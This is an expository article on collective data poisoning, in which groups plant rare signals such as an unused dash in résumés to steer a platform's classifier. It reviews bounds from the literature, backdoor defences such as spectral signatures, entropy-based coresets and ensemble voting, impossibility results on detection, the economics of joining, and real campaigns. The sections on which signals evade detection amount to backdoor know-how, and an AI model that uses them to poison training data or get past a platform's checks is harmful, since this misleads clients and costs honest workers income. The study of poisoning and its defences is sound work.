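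Both papers also give bounds for groups that can't change labels, but both proofs omit some of the data that works against the group. Members whose label is not the target submit their data unchanged, and a few of them already have the signal in their data by chance. Omitting them hardly matters for a small group, but it can make the guarantee false for a large one. Suppose half the platform's users join a single group, the signal set contains one input, and half of all people already have that input. There are two labels, and the target has a probability of 30% everywhere. At that input, the other label then accounts for 35% of the training data and the target for 22.5%, so the success rate is zero. The formula in Battiloro and colleagues' 2025 paper guarantees 33%. Neither paper includes this check.

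In their 2026 statistical framework, Battiloro and colleagues give allies credit. They measure the conflict between group $c$ and another group $d$ at each input $x$ as

$$\Delta_{c\to d}(x) = \max_{y \ne y_c^*}\big[P_d(x,y) - P_d(x,y_c^*)\big].$$

This is positive if group $d$ links the input to another label, zero if it doesn't use the input, and negative if it supports the same label. Without the allowances for sampling error and an imperfect classifier, group $c$ is sure to win at $x$ if

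$$\alpha_c P_c(x) > \sum_{d\ne c}\alpha_d\,\Delta_{c\to d}(x) + (1-\bar\alpha)\,\Delta_{c,0}(x),$$

where $\Delta_{c,0}(x)$ is the same quantity for outsiders. Allies make the sum smaller and can even make it negative.

Suppose there are four groups of 1.5% each, and overcoming the outsiders takes about 4%. If the groups all plant the same signal with the same label, they act as one group of 6% and all succeed. If each plants a different signal, all fail because each group is too small on its own. If they plant the same signal with four different labels, none is guaranteed to succeed, even if all four groups grow equally.

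The condition can be too pessimistic when a group has several opponents, because it adds them up as if they all supported the same rival label. A group of 400 facing two groups of 250 with different labels would win with an optimal classifier, since neither rival label has more than 250 supporters. The condition gives no guarantee in this case because the opponents total 500.

### What a group must know about the others

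To calculate its guarantee, a group needs its own members' unaltered data, a few totals, and the combined conflict with all other groups at the inputs it plans to use. The combined conflict is the hard part to determine, and Battiloro and colleagues describe several levels of knowledge a group might have about it.

In the best case, the platform or a trusted third party publishes the combined conflict without revealing any single group's data. The groups could also calculate it among themselves with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only a sum. Groups that suspect they are allies need to exchange only their planned signals and target labels.

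A group that knows only what kinds of signal the others might plant can estimate the conflict by averaging over those possibilities. This estimate may be too optimistic.

A group that knows only the total size of the other groups has to assume that all of them oppose it at every input. This worst-case assumption is of little use to a small group. For example, if the group spreads its altered examples evenly over five inputs, each input gets only a fifth of its weight, so the group would have to be more than five times as large as all the others combined to get any guarantee.

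All of this works best when groups want to cooperate. A group that announces its signal in advance also tells its opponents which signal to attack. Battiloro and colleagues leave such strategic conflicts to future work.

### How the framework fared in tests

Battiloro and colleagues' main illustration is a simulated city platform that recommends one of four climate measures, such as more greenery or better drainage, for each neighborhood. Each record has 18 features. In one set of simulations, two groups with different target labels each altered some of the two million records. The first group's signal fixed 17 of the features, and the second group's fixed all 17 of the same features, 15 of them, or 13 of them.

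A looser signal, which fixes fewer features, lowered the highest success rate the second group could guarantee, from 99% with 17 features to 42% with 15 and 33% with 13. Such a signal spreads the group's examples over more inputs, so fewer of them land on the inputs the first group uses. Against the loosest signal, the first group needed between 31,000 and 36,000 members to guarantee a 10% success rate, however large the two groups were in total. When the first group knew only the range of signals the second might plant, the estimate rose to between 33,000 and 65,000 members.

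In another set of simulations, four groups made up 40% of 500,000 records and used the same signal. The average guarantee was high when they wanted the same label and close to zero when groups of similar size wanted different ones. Among groups with the same target, it was 97% if they were similar in size but only 25% if one was much larger than the rest. The smaller groups may still have succeeded, since they shared the large group's signal and label, but they had too few members to calculate a useful guarantee from their own data.

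These simulations compare guarantees and don't show how often each group would succeed in steering a trained classifier. To measure that, Battiloro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and gradient-boosted trees on data altered by two groups, which together made up 30% of the total. They used two million synthetic records and 877,909 records from the US Census. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each row of the table covers 30 cases, which differ in the groups' relative sizes and in how far their aims conflict.

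| Data | Cases in which the bound guaranteed anything | Bound held for boosted trees | Bound held for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 22 | 30 | 28 |
| US Census | 21 | 30 | 30 |

Excluding cases in which the bound guaranteed nothing, it held in 20 of 22 cases for logistic regression on synthetic data. Both failures occurred when the groups were in partial conflict. The researchers explain that a linear model could not represent the resulting pattern, so it did not meet the theorem's requirement of being close to optimal. Boosted trees, which are more flexible, never violated the bound, and the groups' success was often not far above it. However, the groups were very large and the data had a limited number of possible inputs, so the test provides little evidence about whether a hundred freelancers could succeed by hiding a dash in long texts.

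### Members are not a random sample

The guarantees rely on the neutrality assumption that each group is a random sample of the population before it alters anything. Real groups usually form around something their members share, such as an employer, a favourite artist or a neighborhood. Even the smart-city example conflicts with the assumption, because Battiloro and colleagues describe each group as residents of neighborhoods with similar problems, such as flooding or extreme heat. These residents' records would differ from the average in the very features that the classifier uses.

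For a group that changes labels, the assumption connects the success rate among people like the members to the success rate across the population. Let $\phi$ be the total variation distance between the members' ordinary inputs and the population's. The two success rates can then differ by at most $\phi$. If members come only from occupations that account for 70% of the platform and are otherwise typical, $\phi = 0.3$, and a guarantee of 90% among people like the members becomes about 60% for the population. The loss may be smaller with a language model, which can apply what it learned about the dash to résumés from other occupations. But if nearly all the members are web developers who want the label "web developer", the training data will contain very few résumés in which the label paired with the dash conflicts with the other words. The group is then not much better off than one that can't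 change labels.

The damage can be greater when members use their own data to estimate the opposition. Suppose the signal appears in one in a thousand of their ordinary résumés. If the population differs from them by only $\phi = 0.01$, the true rate could be eleven in a thousand. With $\Delta = 1$, the critical mass for 90% success then rises from 0.99% to 9.9%. The corrected bounds of Battiloro and colleagues allow for such differences, but the group must know an upper limit on $\phi$, which it can't learn from its own data.

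For a group that can't change labels, the mix of members determines how many examples it can alter. If web developers are 10% of the population but only 3% of the recruits, a group of 9,000 has 270 of them instead of 900. It would need 30,000 members to reach 900.

Neither the contest at a single input nor the collision of two characters in the tokenizer depends on neutrality.

One experiment in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* varied how similar the members of a group were. It used a film recommender trained on 100,000 ratings, and groups of 10, 20 or 50 users gave ten chosen films the highest or lowest rating. The researchers sorted users into ten clusters by taste and drew each group either mostly from one cluster or evenly from all ten. Group size mattered much more than similarity among members. Groups trying to push films down the rankings were usually less effective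 when drawn mostly from one cluster, but similarity made little difference for groups promoting films.

Two groups from clusters with very different tastes still hindered each other when one promoted its films and the other demoted different ones. The experiment involved no planted signal, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers, but it suggests that groups with separate targets can interfere with each other through a shared model.

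Real groups may also share members, which the framework of Battiloro and colleagues rules out. A freelancer who belongs to two groups could put both symbols in her résumé, but in the one-label model she can list only one skill. If the groups want different labels, her résumé helps one of them and counts against the other.

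## Can a platform detect or remove a planted signal?

In most of the experiments so far, the platform trained on whatever data it received. A real platform can check the data before training, use a first model to find altered examples, train in a way that reduces their influence, or test and repair the finished model. It has more options than a customer who buys a finished model because it holds the whole training set and runs the training itself.

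### Checking labels and sources

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, regard manual vetting of large training sets as infeasible, and reading a sample may not reveal the signal. Suppose 100 of 25,000 résumés contain the dash and a reviewer reads 500 at random. She will see about two of them. If 5% of ordinary freelancers also list a skill they don't have, she will find about 25 other wrong labels, and she will have little reason to connect the two résumés that contain the dash.

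Checking where the data come from works better against an intruder than against a collective. Chen and colleagues' attacker had to add extra faces to someone else's dataset. Members of a collective are real users who submit their own résumés, so they pass any identity check.

A platform can also test people's skills instead of trusting the labels they give themselves. This limits members to the weaker feature-only strategy, but every résumé they alter then has a correct label, so checking more labels won't reveal the alterations.

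Comparing new data with old data is more promising. The following procedure is an illustration, not a published defence:

1. Count how many résumés contain each token in data from a period the platform trusts.
2. Count again in the new data and list the tokens whose use has risen sharply.
3. Keep those whose users nearly all have the same label, especially if the rest of their text suggests other labels.
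4. Ask a person to read some of these résumés and check the labels independently.
5. If the token has no honest purpose, delete it from every résumé before training.

A dash that goes from no résumés to 100, nearly all tagged "web developer", would be near the top of the list.

### Spectral signatures

A trained model can reveal altered examples that are hard to spot in the raw data. Tran, Li and Mądry proposed the best-known method for this in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), at a time when they knew of no effective defence. A network that has learned a planted signal represents it strongly because the signal determines the label. One changed pixel is hard to detect among the ordinary differences between photographs, but in the network's later layers the representations of the altered photographs cluster together, apart from the rest.

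The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any altered examples.
2. For every example $x_i$ with a given label, record its representation $R(x_i)$, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from it.
3. Subtract the average representation $\bar R$ for that label, and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score $\big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
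5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat this for every label, and train a new network on what is left.

The platform has to guess the maximum number of altered examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many examples from each label.

A short calculation shows when the altered examples determine the leading direction. Suppose they make up a share $\rho$ of the examples with one label, and their average representation lies a distance $d$ from that of the honest examples. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of $\rho(1-\rho)d^2$ along the line between the averages. If honest examples have a variance of up to $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the added variance dominates only when $d$ is greater than roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{\rho}$. Tran and colleagues prove that

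$$d^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\rho}$$

is enough for a cut-off along the leading direction to misplace less than a share $\rho$ of either group. At $\rho = 10\%$, the averages must be about 8 standard deviations apart. For 100 dashed résumés among some 5,800 tagged "web developer", the requirement is about 19. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, but a smaller group clearly has to stand out more before this method finds it.

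Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs per class. They took 250 or 500 photographs from one class, altered them with a single pixel or a small shape as the signal, and added them to another class. In their main results, the signal succeeded on 74% to nearly 100% of test images before filtering. After filtering, the success rate was within one percentage point of the error rate of a network trained on clean data, measured on the same images, and ordinary accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter missed the most examples (57 of 250) in the run where the signal had worked least well, which is expected because the method relies on the network having learned the signal.

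Spectral signatures did less well in later tests. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reimplemented the method and ran it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy on images with the signal, which should return to about 86% if the defence works. The method restored accuracy to 85% for two clean-label attacks. Accuracy rose only from 20% to 31% against an attack that changed labels on 1.5% of the data, and from 13% to 14% against another that changed labels on 5%.

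The reason for the difference isn't clear. Tran and colleagues took the altered images in each attack from a single class, which gives the representations a common starting point. A collective's members come from every occupation, so the favourable 2018 results may not carry over to them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) builds on the method and applies it to models of computer code, where every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data altered.

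### Training on a clean core

Zhao and Wressnegger published a different approach in July 2026. They look for a coreset, a smaller set of examples that contains enough information to train a good model and almost no altered data. They don't try to identify every altered example.

Their criterion is how uncertain a model remains about an example during training. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is zero if the model puts all its probability on one label, and highest if it considers all labels equally likely. A planted signal is a shortcut to the label, so the model soon becomes confident about the altered examples, while it stays unsure about many honest ones. At any single moment the difference is unreliable, so the method averages over $T$ passes through the data:

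$$\text{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{normalize}\Big(-\sum_{y} p_t(y \mid x)\,\ln p_t(y \mid x)\Big).$$

Here $p_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$ after pass $t$, and the normalisation rescales the entropies in each pass to run from 0 to 1. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data for 10 passes. Use the average entropy of the correctly classified examples as a threshold, and count how many examples lie above it. This number is the size of the coreset.
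2. Train for another pass on all the data.
3. Take the examples with above-average entropy and train the model briefly to be less confident about them, which widens the gap between them and the altered examples.
4. Measure the entropy of every example and add it to a running total. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 40 such passes.
5. Keep the examples with the highest totals, discard the model, and train a new one on them from scratch.

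Zhao and Wressnegger tested the method against eight attacks, with 5% of the training data altered. The table shows two of their image collections.

| Dataset | Success without the defence | Average success with it | Success of the strongest attack | Average accuracy without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 95–100% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 94.4%, 94.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | above 99% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 97.9%, 97.8% |

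On CIFAR-10, the coresets contained 54% to 58% of the data, yet accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points on average. Five earlier defences in the same comparison each failed against at least one attack. Harvey, the best of the five on average, left a mean attack success rate of 15%, and one attack still succeeded against it 75% of the time.

The defence can reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a more varied collection of photographs, it cut the success rate of six attacks to about 0.5% or less, but accuracy under one of these attacks fell from 61.3% to 58.0%. With unaltered training data, the defence reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on Tiny-ImageNet and did not reduce it on CIFAR-10.

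Tests on text are closer to the résumé case. On short film reviews (SST-2), the signal still worked 4.9% of the time when it was a rare word and 12.7% of the time when it was an unusual sentence structure, and the classifier's accuracy was near 92%. The rare-word result is the better guide to what might happen with an unused dash.

These tests used far more altered data than a small collective would supply, since 5% of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images. With 1%, or 500 images, the defence was slightly weaker, though the signal's success rate stayed below 5%. Zhao and Wressnegger explain that a model learns a signal more slowly from fewer examples, so the altered images look more like ordinary difficult ones early in training. The résumé collective needed less than 0.5% of the data, outside the tested range. Zhao and Wressnegger also acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

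### A vote among many models

Some defences come with a guarantee. Khaddaj and colleagues describe methods that split the training set into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions. If the split doesn't depend on what people write, each altered résumé can affect only one model.

Suppose a platform divides 25,000 résumés equally among 250 models and has the models vote on each prediction. One hundred altered résumés can change at most 100 votes. Each changed vote can reduce the leading label's margin over the target label by two, so the prediction is safe if that margin would otherwise be more than 200 votes. Nearly all the models must therefore agree, even though each was trained on only 100 résumés. With fewer models, each would have more résumés to learn from, but 100 altered résumés could then reach most or all of them.

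Khaddaj and colleagues report that methods that prevent any small group of examples from changing a prediction lose a lot of accuracy and can guarantee safety only against very few altered examples. They say this happens because many features a model needs to generalise appear in only a few examples, so these methods also prevent the model from learning them. Differential privacy has a similar side effect.

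### Testing and repairing a finished model

A platform that suspects a particular symbol can estimate the success rate $S$ by adding the symbol to held-out résumés and counting how often the model predicts the target label. It could even test every token in the résumé model's vocabulary. Inserting each of the 30,522 tokens into 500 résumés would take about 15 million predictions, which is manageable for a compact model. This search, too, is an illustration, and it covers only single-token signals. It would also flag legitimate words such as "JavaScript", which presumably push the prediction towards "web developer".

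Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect a planted signal, because it doesn't change the classifier's predictions on ordinary inputs. For example, standard benchmarks missed a hidden action that Pallakonda and colleagues planted in a language model. A monitor that inspected the model's actions detected it every time, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions.

Some repair methods leave the model as it is and blur its inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, analyse one that works in three steps:

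1. Make many copies of an input and add different random noise to each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Average the results.

If the noise is large compared with the signal, an image has nearly the same distribution of noisy copies with or without the signal, so the averaged predictions must be similar.

The noise may have to be very large. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Ben-Dov and colleagues, a faint pattern changes a quarter of the pixels by 2 on a scale of 255. The length of this change, over all pixels and colours, is about 55. With normally distributed noise, the two clouds overlap by about 60% only when the noise has a standard deviation of 55 in every pixel, which would badly degrade the picture. A guarantee that holds for any classifier needs this much noise, but less might be enough in practice. The platform also has to know how large the signal could be. Goldwasser and colleagues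 therefore warn that the method doesn't give absolute immunity.

A platform can also adjust the model itself using a small set of trusted examples. Zhao and Wressnegger compared their method with two such repairs and found that both removed the planted behaviour effectively but reduced ordinary accuracy. Further training on clean text weakened the signal in Souly and colleagues' language models, but it may not work for every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can plant one that survives further training by gradient descent.

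### Does a rare signal give the group away?

A rare signal needs fewer members but might look more suspicious. The table shows whether it does for a platform that has 25,000 résumés and knows from earlier data how common each symbol is. The calculations use the population theorem with a 90% success rate and $\Delta = 1$, and assume that learning takes at least 100 examples.

| Ordinary résumés with the signal | Expected number without a collective | Members needed | Résumés with the signal once they join |
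|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | about 250 | about 270 |
| 1 in 100 | 250 | about 2,270 | about 2,500 |

The increase in every row is far too large to be chance, which would typically change the count by about 5 in the second row and about 16 in the third. Choosing a more common signal doesn't hide the group from this comparison, because the group needs roughly ten members using the signal for every accidental user.

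Without earlier data, the platform sees only that 100 people use an odd symbol, and a large collection of text contains many odd symbols and rare words. The platform has to rely on methods that look for the altered examples as a group, and the evidence gets weaker as the group gets smaller.

Using a rare signal therefore puts the group at a disadvantage mainly when the platform keeps trustworthy old data and compares it with the new. A rare signal is also easier to remove. The platform can delete an otherwise unused dash from every résumé without harming honest users, but deleting a word that many of them need would make the classifier worse.

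### What the impossibility results cover

Three papers argue that detection has fundamental limits, but each of them concerns a different task.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that it's impossible to tell from the data alone whether a feature is natural or planted. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could likewise make a classifier predict "tennis ball", even though it was trained on unaltered data from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The ball also fits the usual definition of a backdoor, a pattern that produces a chosen label when added to an input. A detector that looks only for such patterns therefore can't distinguish the planted hat from the natural ball.

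This argument applies to detectors that make no assumptions about the data or the attack. It doesn't apply to a platform with outside knowledge, such as last year's résumés or a reviewer who knows that punctuation has nothing to do with web development. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence needs an assumption, and they classify existing defences by the assumptions they make. A defence can fail if its assumption is false. Spectral signatures assume that altered examples form a separate cluster in the model's representations. Other methods assume that the signal is small or has a certain shape, or that altered examples don't help the model with honest ones.

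The other general result is a theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same mixture of clean and altered data as the collective-action papers. The detector has to decide only whether anybody altered the dataset, not which examples they altered. It may know the clean distribution perfectly, but it doesn't know the attack. The clean and altered distributions must be at least $1-\beta$ apart in total variation. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and $\beta$ is above zero, then for every such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack for which it does no better than a coin toss.

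The theorem is directly connected to the signal's rarity, although the paper doesn't make this connection. All altered examples lie in the signal set, and at most a share $\xi$ of ordinary ones do, so the two distributions are at least $1-\xi$ apart and $\xi$ can take the place of $\beta$. If nobody else uses the signal, $\xi = 0$ and the theorem no longer rules out detection. A platform that knew the clean distribution exactly could then detect the signal by looking for an input that should never occur.

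Detection can fail when $\xi$ is above zero. Suppose there are a trillion possible résumés, all equally likely, and the collective draws its members' résumés from a secret list of a billion. The list covers 0.1% of ordinary data, so $\xi = 0.001$. Each altered résumé looks ordinary, so the platform could notice the list only if the same résumés kept appearing. With 100 members and a billion résumés to draw from, repeats would almost never occur.

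But a classifier couldn't learn this signal either, since the résumés on a random list have nothing in common. The theorem rules out a universal detector, one that would catch every change in the data, including changes that have no effect on the trained model. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific cases. A collective needs a signal regular enough for a model to learn from about a hundred examples, and a detector can look for that regularity too.

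Goldwasser and colleagues prove the strongest form of undetectability, for an attacker who trains the model. Their first construction adds a hidden check based on digital signatures to any classifier. Someone who can only query the original and altered models can't feasibly find a single input on which they differ. The second can't feasibly be detected even by someone who inspects the full model and its training data, but it works only for certain simple learning methods, such as networks with one hidden layer. In the second construction, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

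None of this protects a group that only supplies data. A platform that trains its own model chooses the random numbers, and the group's members can't insert a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because of spectral signatures. That method's later failures weaken the argument somewhat, but they don't show that such backdoors are undetectable. The proofs do matter to a platform that buys its tagging model from an outside firm.

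### Honest people with rare features

Pichler and colleagues observe that researchers test almost all defences only on models with a backdoor, so they don't report how often the defences raise a false alarm when nobody has planted anything. A filter that removes a fixed amount of data will, in that case, remove the same amount of clean data.

Suppose a platform applies spectral signatures to 25,000 résumés with ten possible labels and allows for up to 100 altered résumés per label. The filter removes 150 résumés from each label, or 1,500 in total. All of these are honest if there is no collective, and 1,400 (93%) are honest if one collective of 100 is present and the filter finds every member.

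When a label has no altered examples, the leading direction reflects some real difference between people, and the filter removes the honest résumés that score highest, which are those furthest from the average. Tran and colleagues tested a mixed class by merging cats and dogs into "pets", and the altered cars still stood out. But the two halves of that class were equally large, so the test provides no evidence about what happens to a small honest minority.

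Khaddaj and colleagues' detector has a similar problem. It assumes that the planted signal is the strongest feature in the data, where the strongest feature is the one for which an additional training example changes the model's predictions most. They trained 100,000 small models on random subsets of the data, estimated how much each example affects the prediction for every other, and searched for groups of examples that strongly support one another. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth in one case) restored accuracy on images with the signal to between 83% and 85% in all eight attacks, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. But where only 1.5% of the images were altered, at least 85% of those removed were unaltered. Their own example of a strong natural feature is a rare breed of dog, since a few more pictures quickly improve accuracy on that breed. The detector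 could flag pictures of that breed if nobody has planted a signal.

Cumulative entropy does the opposite and keeps the examples the model finds difficult. This should help many minorities, and on the traffic signs, accuracy on the two hardest classes matched or exceeded that of ordinary training. It may not help the 100 freelancers whose foreign certificate reliably goes with the label "database administrator". Once the model has learned to associate the certificate with that label, it becomes confident about their résumés, and the method could discard them for the same reason it discards dashed ones. A new model trained without those résumés would label later certificate holders by the rest of their text and get them wrong.

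Average accuracy would hardly show the damage. If certificate holders are 0.4% of the test data and the model goes from classifying all of them correctly to misclassifying all of them, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, about as much as some of Zhao and Wressnegger's results vary between repeated runs. The platform can catch this loss only for groups it knows about, as with independent validation data.

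Comparing the data with older data also produces false alarms. If a new web framework comes out and 100 developers add it to their résumés, its name goes from zero uses to 100, nearly all under one label, just like the dash. But this method gives the reviewer a word to look up instead of 1,500 unrelated résumés to read. She can find out what the framework is in a minute, and she can ask a few certificate holders for a copy before the platform removes anyone's data.

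## Who gains from planting a signal, and when is it an attack?

A group can control the label a classifier assigns, and get past the platform's checks, without earning anything. Freelancers, for example, want the tag "web developer" because they expect it to bring them work. The value of a planted signal therefore depends on what the platform does with the classifier's predictions and how clients respond.

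### From labels to revenue

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect predictions to income with a simple model. Let $X$ be a freelancer's résumé, and let $f(X)$ be 1 if the platform promotes her and 0 if it doesn't. Her revenue is

$$Y = h(X) + \beta f(X) + Z .$$

Here $h(X)$ is what she would earn without promotion, $\beta$ is the extra revenue that promotion brings, and $Z$ is random variation that averages zero. The collective's target label is promotion. Its signal must leave baseline revenue unchanged, so $h(g(x)) = h(x)$, which means that clients don't care about the dash. Members put the signal in their résumés, so a member's revenue has three parts, and each has a simple average. The first, $h(g(X))$, equals $h(X)$ because clients ignore the dash, and it averages $\mathbb{E}[h(X)]$ if the members are a random sample of the population. Under the same condition, the classifier promotes a share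 $S(\alpha)$ of them, so the part that comes from promotion averages $S(\alpha)\beta$. The random variation averages zero. A member's expected revenue is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[h(X)] + S(\alpha)\,\beta ,$$

which is $S(\alpha)\beta$ more than the baseline. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state this as a lower bound, although their assumptions make it exact. If the signal is rare enough that $\xi \le \alpha/2$, the population theorem guarantees a success rate of at least one half, so the gain is at least $\beta/2$.

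Suppose promotion is worth \$200 a month and the collective succeeds 90% of the time. The formula gives each member an average gain of \$180 a month. But the baseline, $\mathbb{E}[h(X)]$, is revenue if the platform promotes nobody. If the old classifier already promoted 30% of the members, they were earning an average of \$60 above that baseline, so planting the signal raises their average income by only \$120.

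The formula also leaves out what members give up. A database administrator who lists "web developer" as her skill may lose database work, but $h$ doesn't include that loss because it depends only on her résumé.

### Who pays for the gain?

In the model, $\beta$ is constant no matter how many people the platform promotes. That is plausible for a badge that clients value in its own right, but less plausible for a place in a ranking, which one person can gain only if another loses it.

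In a hypothetical market, clients offer 1,000 web-development jobs a month at \$500 each, spread evenly over the 5,000 freelancers tagged as web developers, so each freelancer earns \$100 a month on average. If 1,000 database administrators obtain the tag by planting a signal, the same \$500,000 is split among 6,000 people, who earn about \$83 each. The newcomers gain roughly \$83,000 in total, and the original 5,000 lose the same amount. An organiser who had measured $\beta$ beforehand would have expected \$100 per person.

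Clients can lose too. Some will hire a database administrator for a job she can't do, and if that happens often, they may leave the platform, which hurts the platform and everyone who works through it. If the classifier was overlooking real web developers, better tags for them would improve the match between clients and workers, though competitors who had benefited from the error would still lose income.

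### Why would anyone join?

Even a profitable plan needs people to carry it out. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that members of a large group have a reason to leave the work to others when they share in the benefit anyway. Hardt and colleagues apply his argument to algorithms. Joining costs each person $c$, a member of a collective of size $\alpha$ gets a benefit of $S(\alpha)$, and an outsider gets a share $\gamma$ of that benefit without doing anything. Joining pays if

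$$S(\alpha) - c > \gamma S(\alpha), \qquad\text{or}\qquad S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma} .$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the success rate has to exceed 0.5. For a signal with $\xi = 0.001$ and the least favourable suboptimality gap ($\Delta = 1$), the critical mass for that rate is at most $0.001/0.501$, or about 0.2% of the population, which is 200 people on a platform of 100,000. Past this point, everyone has a reason to join, and Hardt and colleagues call the collective self-sustaining.

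Below this threshold, nobody has a reason to join unless someone covers the gap between the cost of joining and the guaranteed benefit. Hardt and colleagues suggest that an investor could do so, and the same numbers give a rough price. Suppose full success is worth \$100 to a member and joining costs \$20. The theorem guarantees nothing to the first 100 recruits, so each would need the full \$20. The next 100 need less and less as the guaranteed success rate rises. The total is about \$2,800 if the investor can pay each recruit exactly her shortfall.

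The result depends heavily on $\gamma$. One more member hardly changes the success rate, so joining can be worthwhile only if members get something that outsiders don't. With a planted signal, that is probably knowledge of the signal, because anyone who learns about the dash can use it. If using it takes no effort, $\gamma$ is roughly the chance that an outsider finds out. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the required success rate reaches 100%, and joining is never worthwhile. The organiser therefore wants to keep the signal secret from outsiders but has to explain it to at least 200 people, or more if some make mistakes.

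Real groups often do better than this calculation suggests. Solanki and colleagues point to later research on how a committed core can draw in others and how communities manage shared resources. People also differ in how many others must act before they join in. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes Thomas Schelling's account, in which people with the lowest thresholds act first and bring in those with slightly higher ones.

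Such a cascade is harder to start with a planted signal, because early members see no result. The first few dozen altered résumés may have no effect on the classifier, and nothing can change until the platform trains a new model. The core therefore has to be people who will act for reasons other than visible results.

For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues spent two years following 43 leading music fans from 12 Chinese fan clubs, each with more than 100,000 followers. These organisers work out how a platform's algorithm seems to behave and give instructions that millions of ordinary fans carry out. The fans do this unpaid because they are attached to a singer. Freelancers who compete for jobs have no comparable bond, unless a union or a shared grievance supplies one.

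### What happens when the signal spreads?

Suppose the campaign succeeds, thousands of freelancers hear about it and add the dash to their résumés, and the platform later retrains its classifier on those résumés. No published experiment covers this situation, but the population theorem suggests what would happen.

If the new users keep their honest labels, perhaps because the platform tests skills, they unintentionally work against the people planting the signal. In the training data, they look just like people who use the dash by accident, so $\xi$ rises. The table applies the theorem to 100,000 people, again with $\Delta = 1$.

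| Outsiders who use the signal with honest labels | Members needed for 50% success | Members needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 990 |
| 1% | 1,960 | 9,090 |
| 5% | 9,090 | 33,300 |

When 5% of outsiders use the dash, a group that once needed 200 members to make joining worthwhile needs about 9,000. It probably needs even more, because $\gamma$ is also higher once so many outsiders know the signal. The signal's rarity is a shared resource. Each extra user benefits a little but makes the signal less rare for everyone else, and the members who keep altering their labels have to make up the loss.

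The outcome depends on where the new labels come from. Users who also list "web developer" as their skill in effect join the collective and strengthen the signal. A platform that trains on its own earlier predictions would strengthen it too, since the old classifier has already given these people the target label. The false tag might even become true, because a database administrator who keeps getting web-development jobs may eventually learn web development. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it performativity when predictions change what they predict. An organiser who expects honest labels could switch to a new symbol before each retraining, but would have to coordinate everyone again each time.

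### Attempts on real platforms

Researchers have documented many coordinated attempts to influence algorithms, but those described in this literature resemble signal planting only in part.

Fans run the largest campaigns. Xiao and colleagues report that fans pushed celebrity topics up the trending list of Weibo, a Chinese social network, so persistently that in December 2020 the company gave entertainment its own list. Fans of Korean pop music played songs on mute to raise their rank on the streaming service Melon, until Melon stopped counting muted plays in 2023. By one estimate, this manipulation generated \$33.2 million in revenue in 2022. These fans worked together to alter the data behind a ranking, but they only inflated the numbers for a song or topic. They did not plant a hidden feature that a user could later add to something else.

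Search-engine campaigns are closer in form because they tie a trigger to a result. In 2018, activists upvoted Reddit posts in large numbers so that Google's image search would associate the word "idiot" with Donald Trump. Vincent and colleagues mention an earlier effort to attach sexually explicit results to the name of Rick Santorum, a former US senator. Anyone who typed the trigger got the chosen result, much as anyone who uses the dash gets the chosen tag. But the triggers were a common word and a public name, and the participants wanted to embarrass someone, not to get a better label for themselves.

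Gig workers have the motive that Hardt and colleagues describe, but no account cited here shows them pairing a rare signal with a target label. Some Uber and Lyft drivers have given false information about their availability. In the #DeclineNow campaign, which Bhange and colleagues cite, DoorDash delivery drivers refused low-paying orders together so that the algorithm would raise its offers. That campaign acts on a system already in use and doesn't depend on retraining. The closest match to the résumé example comes from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where studies cited by Hardt and colleagues found freelancers coordinating what data they gave the algorithm.

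Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated a campaign that works through training. Fans of a little-known artist each add the artist's new song to a playlist they own, and the platform's model learns from the playlists which song should follow which. The researchers inserted the song into a small random share of a million Spotify playlists. They then used the full set to train a model that the streaming service Deezer has used for its listeners.

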